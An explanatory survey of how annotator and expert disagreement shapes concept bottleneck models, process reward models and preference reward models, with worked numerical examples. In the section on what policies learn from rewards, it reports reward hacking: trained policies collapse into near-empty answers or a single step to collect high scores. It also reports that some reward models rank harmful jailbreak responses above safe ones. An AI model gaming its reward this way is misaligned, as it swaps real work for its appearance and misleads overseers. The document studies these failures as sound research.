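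To avoid this guesswork, Collins and colleagues collected a new dataset, CUB-S. They asked 89 crowd workers to label all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, for two photographs each. The workers selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was, which produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. About half of the photographs were ones the models had often got wrong.

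Most workers' probabilities were reasonably accurate when compared with the average labels for the species, though many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple inflate that accuracy. A few workers were far off. As a group, the workers set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. When Collins and colleagues used the answers as corrections, some changed a wrong species prediction to the right one and others did the reverse. Training on softened CUB labels recovered only part of the loss.

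Each CUB-S label records one person's doubt, not a disagreement between people. Collins and colleagues came closest to studying disagreement when they averaged the original CUB annotations over each species. Corrections based on these averages worked markedly better than corrections based on individual annotations. But the averages combine different people's labels for different photographs, so they also include real differences between birds of the same species.

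### Two experts correct the same concept

Suppose a model predicts whether a mole is malignant from one concept, $c$, which is 1 if the border is irregular and 0 if it is not. The model computes a score called the logit, $-1 + 4c$, and converts it into a probability. One expert sets $c$ to 1, and the model gives a probability of 0.95. Another sets $c$ to 0, and the model gives 0.27. A developer who wants a single answer can average either the experts' labels or the resulting probabilities.

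Averaging the concept sets $c$ to 0.5:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-1 + 4 \times 0.5)}} = 0.73$$

Averaging the answers gives a lower result:

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.61$$

The results differ because the function that converts a logit into a probability is nonlinear. If the clinic orders a biopsy at 0.7 or above, only the first method leads to a biopsy, although both start from the same two judgements.

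Averaging the concept labels assumes that a border can be half irregular and that the model's curve gives the correct risk for such a mole at 0.5. This is reasonable for a property that varies by degree, provided that $f$ was trained on intermediate values. If $f$ was trained only on zeros and ones, its training did not determine its output at 0.5.

Averaging the answers assumes that the border either is or is not irregular and that each expert is equally likely to be right. The developer can give one expert's answer more weight if there is evidence that this expert is more reliable. If the first expert has an 80% chance of being right, the weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.27$, or about 0.81.

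Neither assumption holds if the experts use different definitions, because both may be right by their own. The effect of a correction then depends on which definition $f$ learned. Suppose the training labels came from dermatologists with a strict definition. The weight of 4 then describes how much more often strongly irregular moles are malignant. If an expert with a broad definition enters a 1 for a mildly irregular border, the model treats it as strongly irregular and gives 0.95, although its training data recorded such borders as 0. The expert has made the prediction worse by correctly applying a reasonable definition. Showing the person making the correction the definition behind the training labels would avoid this. If those labels came from a mixture of experts, the developer can report both 0.95 and 0.27, so the clinic can see that the decision depends on how it defines an irregular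 border.

A model can also learn when to ask for a correction. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to either predict each concept or hand it to a person, with a penalty for asking too often. In tests on CUB, the people were simulated, and their mistakes reflected the annotators' recorded doubts. Handing concepts to them did not improve final accuracy. The training loss rewards a handover when the person's answer matches the recorded label, so for a disputed concept the model would learn to consult whichever expert agrees with the dataset.

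### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

A concept prediction of 0.6 may mean that the model was trained on too few similar examples, or that the example is ambiguous and people would disagree about it. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, built a text model called CREDENCE that estimates these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Five small predictors estimate each concept from the same text, and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval. A wider interval indicates more uncertainty due to limited training data. A separate output learns from annotators' labels to predict how ambiguous the text is.

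Mukherjee and colleagues ran their main test on restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. The ambiguity output correlated at 0.785 with the human labels, compared with 0.356 for the best earlier method. When they removed that output, the correlation fell to 0.356, so comparing several predictors could not replace training on human judgements.

But the human labels in this test recorded how often annotators marked a concept as "unknown". For example, one review in the dataset reads only "Disappointing.", and its readers may all agree that it does not mention the noise level. Predicting "unknown" is easier than predicting which readers will disagree with each other. On datasets of hate speech and emotions, the best correlations with annotator disagreement were 0.463 and 0.198.

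Because the five predictors learn from the same labels, the interval measures how much the model's design and training affect its estimate, not how far apart the experts are. Suppose the predictors put the irregular border from the earlier example between 0.4 and 0.6. With the logit $-1 + 4c$, the answer would lie between 0.65 and 0.80, a range that excludes both experts' answers, 0.27 and 0.95. An overseer needs the ambiguity output to see how much the experts disagree.

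Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting concept values. Correcting the concepts with the highest predicted ambiguity improved accuracy on the reviews by 18.7 percentage points, while correcting those on which the predictors varied most improved it by 6.4. They conclude that people should spend their time on ambiguous concepts. However, the corrections used single "ground-truth" labels, and human labels are least dependable for ambiguous concepts. The comparison is also hard to interpret because they describe replacing the top five concepts, but the reviews have only four.

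### Spreading a few expert labels

Debole and colleagues' VH-CBM, another recent design, reduces the number of concept labels that experts have to supply. It takes the labels from people and uses a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, only to judge which images are similar. Some developers use these models to supply the labels instead, but those labels are often wrong.

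The vision-language model gives similar images similar embeddings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby known values, then extends the human labels to the other images. The influence of a labeled image $z'$ on a new image $z$ depends on the distance between their embeddings:

$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns the scale $\alpha$ and the length $\rho$ from the data. The similarity falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of $\rho$ and to about 1% at $3\rho$. The method's uncertainty is high far from any labeled image, and Debole and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

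When only 340 of the CUB training images (7%) had concept labels, VH-CBM's average F1 score for concepts was 0.82 or 0.89, depending on which model supplied the embeddings. An ordinary concept model scored 0.70 with the same number of labeled images and 0.86 with all the training images labeled. On a set of skin lesion images, again with 340 labeled, VH-CBM scored 0.67 or 0.66 and the ordinary model 0.56. VH-CBM's probabilities were also much closer to the observed frequencies, with a calibration error of about 0.02 on both datasets, compared with 0.32 or more for the ordinary model.

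Debole and colleagues assume the human labels are trustworthy. They took the labels from existing datasets and did not test the method with conflicting labels. A disputed label could do more harm here than in ordinary training because the skin dataset has about 7,000 training images, so each of the 340 labeled images stands in for about 20 others. If one dermatologist with a strict definition labels all 340, the method will apply that definition to the whole collection, and its low calibration error will show only that the predictions match that dermatologist's labels.

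The small number of labels also means it takes less work to find out whether experts agree. Five dermatologists could each label the same 340 images, for 1,700 readings in total, about a quarter of the number needed for one dermatologist to label the whole training set. The developer could then measure agreement on each concept before extending any of the labels.

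## Process reward models with disputed step labels

A process reward model's step scores are usually combined into one score for the solution, so occasional disagreements about steps can lead to frequent disagreements about whole solutions. If two annotators agree on each step 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent across steps, they agree on every step of a ten-step solution with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. To agree on every step of nine out of ten such solutions, they would have to agree on about 99% of steps.

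Real disagreements are rarely independent. Two mathematicians who differ over how much a proof must spell out will disagree wherever the same kind of gap appears. If they agree on 90% of the steps in a set of ten-step solutions, they could agree completely on 90% of the solutions, with all their disagreements in the remaining tenth, or on none of them, with one disputed step in each. A developer therefore needs to measure agreement on whole solutions as well as on steps.

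### What the model learns from a split

Suppose 60% of annotators accept a certain kind of step and 40% reject it. A model trained on everyone's labels learns to give that kind of step a probability of about 0.6, as with the soft labels described earlier. A model trained on majority votes learns to give it a probability close to 1.

When annotators stop labeling at the first error, later steps are labeled only by those who accepted the earlier ones. If 60% of annotators accept step 4, only they can label steps 5 to 10. If step 7 contains the same kind of gap as step 4, they will probably accept it too, so the model learns a score of 0.6 for step 4 and nearly 1 for step 7. The product is about 0.6, which is the share of annotators who would accept both steps. If everyone labels every step, the model learns 0.6 for both, and the product of 0.36 counts the same dispute twice.

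### Combining the step scores

The table compares two versions of a ten-step solution. In the first, nine steps score 0.98 and one disputed step scores 0.6. In the second, a majority vote has hidden the dispute, and all ten steps score 0.98.

| Rule | Dispute kept | Dispute hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| First step below 0.5 | no error | no error |
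| First step below 0.8 | error at the disputed step | no error |

The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently. A second, longer solution with 20 steps, each scored 0.96, has a product of 0.44 and a minimum of 0.96. Every step in it is slightly doubtful, so it ranks below the solution with the disputed step by product, but it ranks above that solution by minimum.

First-error scoring gives the position of the first wrong step instead of a grade, so the result depends on the cutoff for calling a step wrong. A cutoff of 0.5 is common, but when Lightman and colleagues used their large model to label steps for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. A step that 40% of annotators reject would therefore pass under the common cutoff but fail under theirs.

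"Let's Verify Step by Step" found that the rule for combining step scores into a solution score made little difference. It compared the product and the minimum, counting "neutral" steps either as positive or as negative. The four combinations found the right answer on 77.4% to 78.2% of 500 problems, a range of four problems. However, the reward model chose from 1,860 attempts per problem, so it could often have picked one without a doubtful step. The rule could matter more with only a few attempts.

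### Labels from finished solutions

Monte Carlo labeling avoids expert disputes because no expert labels the steps. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. Developers often convert the score to a binary label, marking the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Checking every step of a ten-step solution with eight continuations each takes 80 runs. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer runs because it finds the first error by binary search. It tests a step in the middle, then searches the later half if any continuation succeeds and the earlier half if none do.

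The method labels a step by whether the completer can still succeed from it, rather than by whether the step is valid. Suppose a valid step leads to a hard subproblem that the completer solves 10% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and in that case the method labels the valid step "wrong". If a step instead contains an error that the completer repairs 10% of the time, the method labels it "correct" with probability 57%, the same as for the valid step.

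The method also settles disputes about rigour leniently. In the fraction example, continuations from the disputed multiplication by $3x-7$ can easily reach the right answer, 14, so the step counts as correct. A restatement that adds nothing would count as correct for the same reason.

### Mismatches with human labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where experts had marked the first error in each flawed solution. The F1 score combines the share of correct solutions that a model accepts with the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error. The table also gives both shares for Omni-MATH, the hardest set of problems. The last column shows how often the model picked, from eight attempts, one with the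 right answer, averaged over seven other tests.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | First errors found, Omni-MATH | F1, all problems | Right answer from eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 54.4% | 12.1% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 95.4% | 22.3% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 86.3% | 29.8% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

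The model trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected nearly half of the correct olympiad solutions, as one would expect if the completer often failed to finish them. On grade-school problems, which the completer could usually solve, the Monte Carlo-trained model had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. A model trained on an older Monte Carlo dataset had the opposite bias, accepting 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but finding only 4.0% of the first errors.

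The last column reverses the order of the three sources. A model does well at choosing among attempts if it can predict the final answer, which is close to what Monte Carlo labels measure. The differences are small, though, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three models, at 66.2%. ProcessBench is the more relevant test for an overseer who wants to check reasoning. It may somewhat favour human labels, because PRM800K's labelers also stopped at the first error. It also leaves out solutions on which experts could not reach three matching votes, so these F1 scores don't cover the most disputed steps.

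In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight continuations from every step of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, using four completers, and compared the error positions labeled this way with the experts'. Most labels that placed the error too early came from problems the completer rarely solved. Labels placed it too late when the completer repaired the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. For a strong completer, these late labels were concentrated in problems it usually solved. On such problems, the label was usually close to the experts' position but often did not match it exactly.

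Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReARTeR* that most questions received very high Monte Carlo scores, while difficult ones often received zero. They switched to a stronger completer for the difficult questions and dropped any that still scored zero.

### Correcting and filtering the labels

Ding and colleagues divide a step's score by the rate at which the completer solves the problem from scratch, capped at 1, to account for the completer's ability. If three of eight continuations succeed and the completer normally solves the problem half the time, the label is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. They use these soft labels near the predicted error, where its position is least certain. The soft labels, together with a rule for selecting problems the completer can usually solve, raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The 0.75 is the completer's success rate relative to its usual rate, not a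 share of annotators or one annotator's confidence, so it isn't evidence that a quarter of experts would reject the step.

Zhang and colleagues instead kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data survived, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. This filter probably removes many disputes about rigour, because a strict judge will mark a gap in the reasoning as an error even when continuations from that step still reach the correct answer. The reward model then gets little training on the steps where an overseer most needs guidance.

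*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the two methods to agree on every step. Its solutions have only a few main stages, such as analysing a bug and designing a test that exposes it. Longer solutions would give the methods more chances to disagree, as they do with annotators. If the methods agreed on each step with an independent probability of 90%, only 35% of ten-step solutions would meet the requirement.

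### Unsupervised process reward models

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues also removed the known answers. For each possible position of the first error, they write a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. They add up the log-probabilities that an ordinary language model gives these signs. The model scores about 13 solutions together, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A process reward model then learns to choose positions with high scores.

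The joint score can become very high when every solution gets the same verdict, such as "no error", regardless of what the solutions contain. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a batch receives either "no error" or "error at step 1".

The unsupervised model's average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. Its score falls between the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues reported for Monte Carlo labels and the 56.5 they reported for human labels, although the underlying models differ. The unsupervised model had seen PRM800K's solutions in training without the labels, but it found the human-marked first error in only 33% of the flawed solutions.

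It still did as well as a model trained on human labels at choosing among eight attempts, scoring 60.1% against 60.0%. This is weak evidence that the labels are equally good, because all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

Unsupervised training does not resolve expert disputes either. It replaces many annotators' standards with those of one language model, which Gadetsky and colleagues instructed to be a "strict mathematical reasoning judge". The resulting labels may be consistent, but they do not show an overseer which steps people would dispute.

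### Errors that later steps repair

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, addresses a different weakness of first-error labels, which do not record whether a later step fixes the mistake. The method estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

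$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If repair is impossible, $\beta_t$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the product of the step scores. If repair is possible, a dispute need not lower the score permanently. Suppose the unguarded multiplication in the fraction example brings $p$ down to 0.6, and the next step meets the strict marker's objection by checking that $3x-7$ is not zero. If that step has a break probability of 0 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p$ rises to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9$, or 0.96.

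PRM800K contains few human labels for repairs because most of its labelers stopped at the first error. The model therefore learns about repairs largely from solutions labeled only as right or wrong overall. When a solution ends correctly, training usually lowers the break probabilities of its steps and raises their repair probabilities. Since a skipped justification rarely changes the answer, this probably favours the lenient side of a dispute about rigour, as Monte Carlo labels do.

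The method reached an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench using a fifth of PRM800K's step labels plus the outcome labels. An ordinary process reward model trained only on the human step labels scored 56.6. Without the possibility of repair, the new method scored 64.5, so most of the gain came from other changes, including the added outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues' final model, which had far more step-level training data, scored higher, at 70.5.

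Repair mattered more for choosing which partial solutions to continue, where removing it lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9%. Neither test shows how the method handles disputes, since ProcessBench has one label per solution and the other test checks final answers.

### Choosing which solutions experts check

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is meant for developers who still pay for expert labels and want to use them where they help most. A verifier, a model that checks solutions, examines each solution several times, and its consistency is the share of runs that give the most common verdict. If four of eight runs find no error, three locate an error at step 4 and one locates it at step 5, the consistency is 0.5. Experts mainly label the solutions with the lowest consistency, and the verifier trains on their labels before the next round.

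A verifier may be inconsistent on a step because it lacks a skill that experts have, in which case their labels are valuable. It may also be inconsistent because the step is open to dispute, and then a single expert's label would teach it only one side. Comparing the verifier's consistency with the experts' agreement on the same solutions would show how often each happens.

Lightman and colleagues instead chose solutions that their reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions, so experts were more likely to be able to correct it. They estimated that this made labeling 2.6 times as efficient. But a large reward model supplied the labels in that experiment, so the estimate does not account for disagreements between people.

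Wu and colleagues reduce disputes by telling annotators to tolerate a flaw that two or three sentences could fix. Three experts then label each solution independently. A label counts only if all three find the solution correct, or if at least two find an error within a two-step window.

This rule treats the two sides of a dispute unequally. Suppose 60% of experts would accept a solution and 40% would reject it at the same step. Three randomly chosen experts would all accept it 22% of the time, and at least two would reject it 35% of the time. In the remaining 43% of cases, one expert rejects it and the solution is dropped. So 62% of the disputed solutions that are kept are labeled "wrong", although most experts would accept them.

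For the final stage of training, Wu and colleagues also remove highly ambiguous cases that even experts find difficult. The reward in that stage is −1 if the verifier is wrong about whether an error exists. Otherwise it is $\lambda^d$, where $d$ is the distance in steps from the labeled error and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a verifier that places the error one step off still gets partial credit of 0.5.

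On their own test set, the finished verifier scored an F1 of 83.1 for detecting whether a solution contains an error and 74.7 for locating the exact step. A much larger model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, scored 76.3 and 67.3. The test labels had passed the same agreement rule, so these figures do not measure how well the verifier performs when experts still disagree.

### What a model learns from the rewards

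Developers can also use step scores to train the policy, the model that writes the solutions. This training can act only on reasoning that the policy writes down.

None of the experiments described above tests whether a policy comes to favour steps that experts disagree about. The closest evidence comes from Gadetsky and colleagues, who studied how policies exploit process reward models. One policy, trained with a reward model based on PRM800K's human labels, collapsed within 50 rounds into writing almost empty responses, which still received a reward of about 0.65. Another, trained with the unsupervised reward model, learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which received rewards of 0.94 to 0.99.

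Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third reward model with ordinary supervision, using labels from the unsupervised one. The policy stopped writing empty responses and instead put its whole solution into a single long step. They conclude that the kind of exploitation depends mainly on the pattern of the labels and less on the training method.

In these experiments, the reward for a solution was close to its lowest step score, so a policy could gain by leaving out any step that might score badly. That includes a disputed step that scores 0.6, even if the solution needs it. If a majority vote has raised that score to 0.98, the policy no longer gains this way by omitting the step. But it also gains little by adding a justification that would satisfy the other 40% of experts, and omitting the justification may be easier. Disputed labels could therefore push a policy away from contested steps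 or towards them, depending on how the developer merged the labels.

Gan and colleagues limit exploitation by adding step scores only when the final result passes an automatic check. This prevents empty responses from receiving step rewards, but a contested step in a successful solution still receives its full score.

A direct test would be to train one policy on majority labels and another on the share of experts who accept each step. Several experts would then independently label solutions that each policy wrote before and after training. If agreement among the experts fell more for the policy trained on majority labels, the disputes hidden by those labels would be a likely cause.

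## Preference and rubric reward models when raters disagree

Preference reward models usually learn from the pooled comparisons of many raters. Training a chatbot to score well on such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each response a single score, so it reduces conflicting preferences to one ranking.

### The ranking that pooled comparisons produce

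*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers a given response to a random alternative. This ranking is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

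| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. The reason is that the loss reaches its minimum when, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(a)-s(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

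Here $s$ is the score and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Each response's predicted win rates have the same sum as its observed win rates, but the rates for individual pairs can differ. In the example, the best-fitting scores imply a 58% chance that B beats A, although only 40% of raters preferred B. B's total still matches because the scores also imply an 82% chance that B beats C, although every rater preferred B.

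Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses the developer collected. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give any response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here. But nobody ranks B last, while 40% of raters rank A last, so B may be the better compromise. The comparisons cannot settle this because they don't record how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

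To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

| Response | Benefit to high-income students (80%) | Benefit to low-income students (20%) | Average benefit |
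|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Mentions the grant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

Raters prefer leaving out the grant in four out of five comparisons, although mentioning it has the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if disagreement acts like random noise with the same spread for every response. A model trained on numerical ratings would learn the average benefit directly, but only if raters use the scale in the same way.

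The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. Experts who know how a developer will use their labels could exaggerate their objections to the strongest rival of their preferred answer.

Preference labels can conflict even when raters agree with each other, if they were asked different questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward model's training data does not indicate which question the raters answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response above a safe one for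 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the combined data. A model trained on the harmlessness data did so for only 3.7%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

### Splits that look like clear preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often annotators disagree and why. In the MultiPref dataset, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which all preferences were slight.

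Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the split pairs and assigned causes to them. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
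| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. They identified the causes by their own interpretation, and agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, so length and format probably matter less when specialists judge a diagnosis or a proof.

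Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and found that it scored the most sharply disputed pairs of responses more like pairs with a clear preference than like ties. The gap between its scores for the two responses averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 0.86 when most of them called it a tie, 1.22 when they were split, and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides.

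Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small gap between two responses' reward scores as a sign that raters were split. The models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at telling split pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help. Even a well-fitted gap would be ambiguous, because it is close to zero both when everyone finds the two responses equally good and when raters have strong preferences but divide evenly.

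### Giving each response a mean and a spread

A reward model can represent the two situations differently if it predicts a distribution of scores. In the simplest version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

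where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices raters made. A response that divides raters should get a large $\sigma$.

A developer can then avoid divisive responses by ranking each one by a score near the bottom of its distribution instead of by the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with the 1st percentile on the combined HH-RLHF data. The share of jailbreaks for which the harmful response ranked higher fell from 30.5% to 20.3%. In a version that predicts a probability for each of several score levels, it fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by at most two percentage points. This caution suits safety, but in an ordinary dispute between experts it would give the harshest raters something close to a veto.

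Zhang and colleagues improved the training by using all the annotators' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their mean-and-spread models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying split pairs, and predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, which is better than chance but still unreliable for any single pair.

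Comparisons also do not determine the scale of the spread. Suppose two responses have mean scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%. If all four numbers double, the probability stays the same, so we cannot tell from the comparisons which set is right. Adding the same constant to both means also leaves the probability unchanged.

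Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two anchors. Each anchor is a quality threshold, for example "acceptable" and "good", and each response gets a label for whether it reaches each one. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that a response reaches thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

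If the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, a response that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that 69% call acceptable and 50% call good also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2.

Doubling every mean and spread would not change the order of the responses, even if the developer penalises spread. Anchors matter when a developer interprets the spread in absolute terms, such as "raters typically differ by one grade". Fang and colleagues also found that, without anchors, the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. Adding anchors weakened this correlation.

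When trained with anchors on a third dataset, HelpSteer3, models picked the better response in 79.9% to 83.8% of the pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 77.7% to 79.4% without anchors. On a second benchmark, the ranges were 61.4% to 63.0% with anchors and 60.3% to 60.9% without. Some of the gain may come from learning from another capable model, because the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, and the models without anchors did not receive these labels. Each source gave a response only one score, so the labels contained no disagreement between people. Asking several experts whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good would capture any such disagreement.

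Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a chatbot. The chatbot's quality, as scored by a larger reward model, soon declined when the training reward came from majority votes or from the mean-and-spread model without anchors, but it held up when the mean-and-spread model had anchors.

### Ratings with two peaks

A reward model that represents ratings as a normal distribution can have only one peak. If half of the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the model's most likely rating is 2, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such splits are common in HelpSteer2. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters differed by at least two points on the helpfulness of 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings.

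Their model can represent any shape of distribution. During training, it takes a recorded rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating survives at noise level $t$. A small network sees $r_t$, $t$ and a language model's representation of the prompt and response, and learns to predict $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, which may form two or more clusters.

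Wang and colleagues compared these ratings with those of HelpSteer2's annotators. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the overall distribution of ratings for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was closer on the other two measures. The comparison did not include a model that predicted only a mean and a spread for each response, so it does not show how much the extra peaks help.

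The model predicted separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which annotators were within one point of each other, so an overseer could not treat separate clusters as proof of a dispute. Penalising spread in the predictions barely improved the choice of responses. With 32 candidates per prompt, it raised average accuracy on five kinds of task with checkable answers from 57.64% to 57.80%.

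### Protecting the worst-off group

Predicting a spread does not determine which response the chatbot should give. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group of raters $u$ and choose the policy $\pi$ that does best for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big)$$

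The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. In the Pell Grant example, the worst-off group gets 0.2 if the chatbot leaves out the grant and 0.9 if it mentions it, so under this rule the chatbot mentions it. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group more as its preferences become more distinct and its share of the data shrinks. In a test with movie reviews, most of the feedback favoured positive reviews and a minority favoured short ones. The policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length.

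Group size does not affect the rule's choice. Suppose one response has a benefit of 0.9 for 99% of people and 0.4 for the other 1%, and another has a benefit of 0.5 for everyone. The rule selects the second, which is worse by 0.4 for the 99% and better by 0.1 for the 1%. The rule also requires comparing scores across groups. Adding a constant to one group's scores leaves all that group's predicted preferences unchanged but can change which group appears worst off, so the developer has to choose a common zero point.

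*RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes a related method that works on the training loss. Apart from a similar penalty, it minimises

$$\max_w \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$'s comparisons and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. Training therefore concentrates on the group with the highest loss. But a group can have a high loss because its own members disagree. If one group splits 90–10 on every comparison and another splits 60–40, a model that predicts both perfectly still has losses of 0.33 and 0.67. The method would put all the weight on the second group, although no model could predict its choices better.

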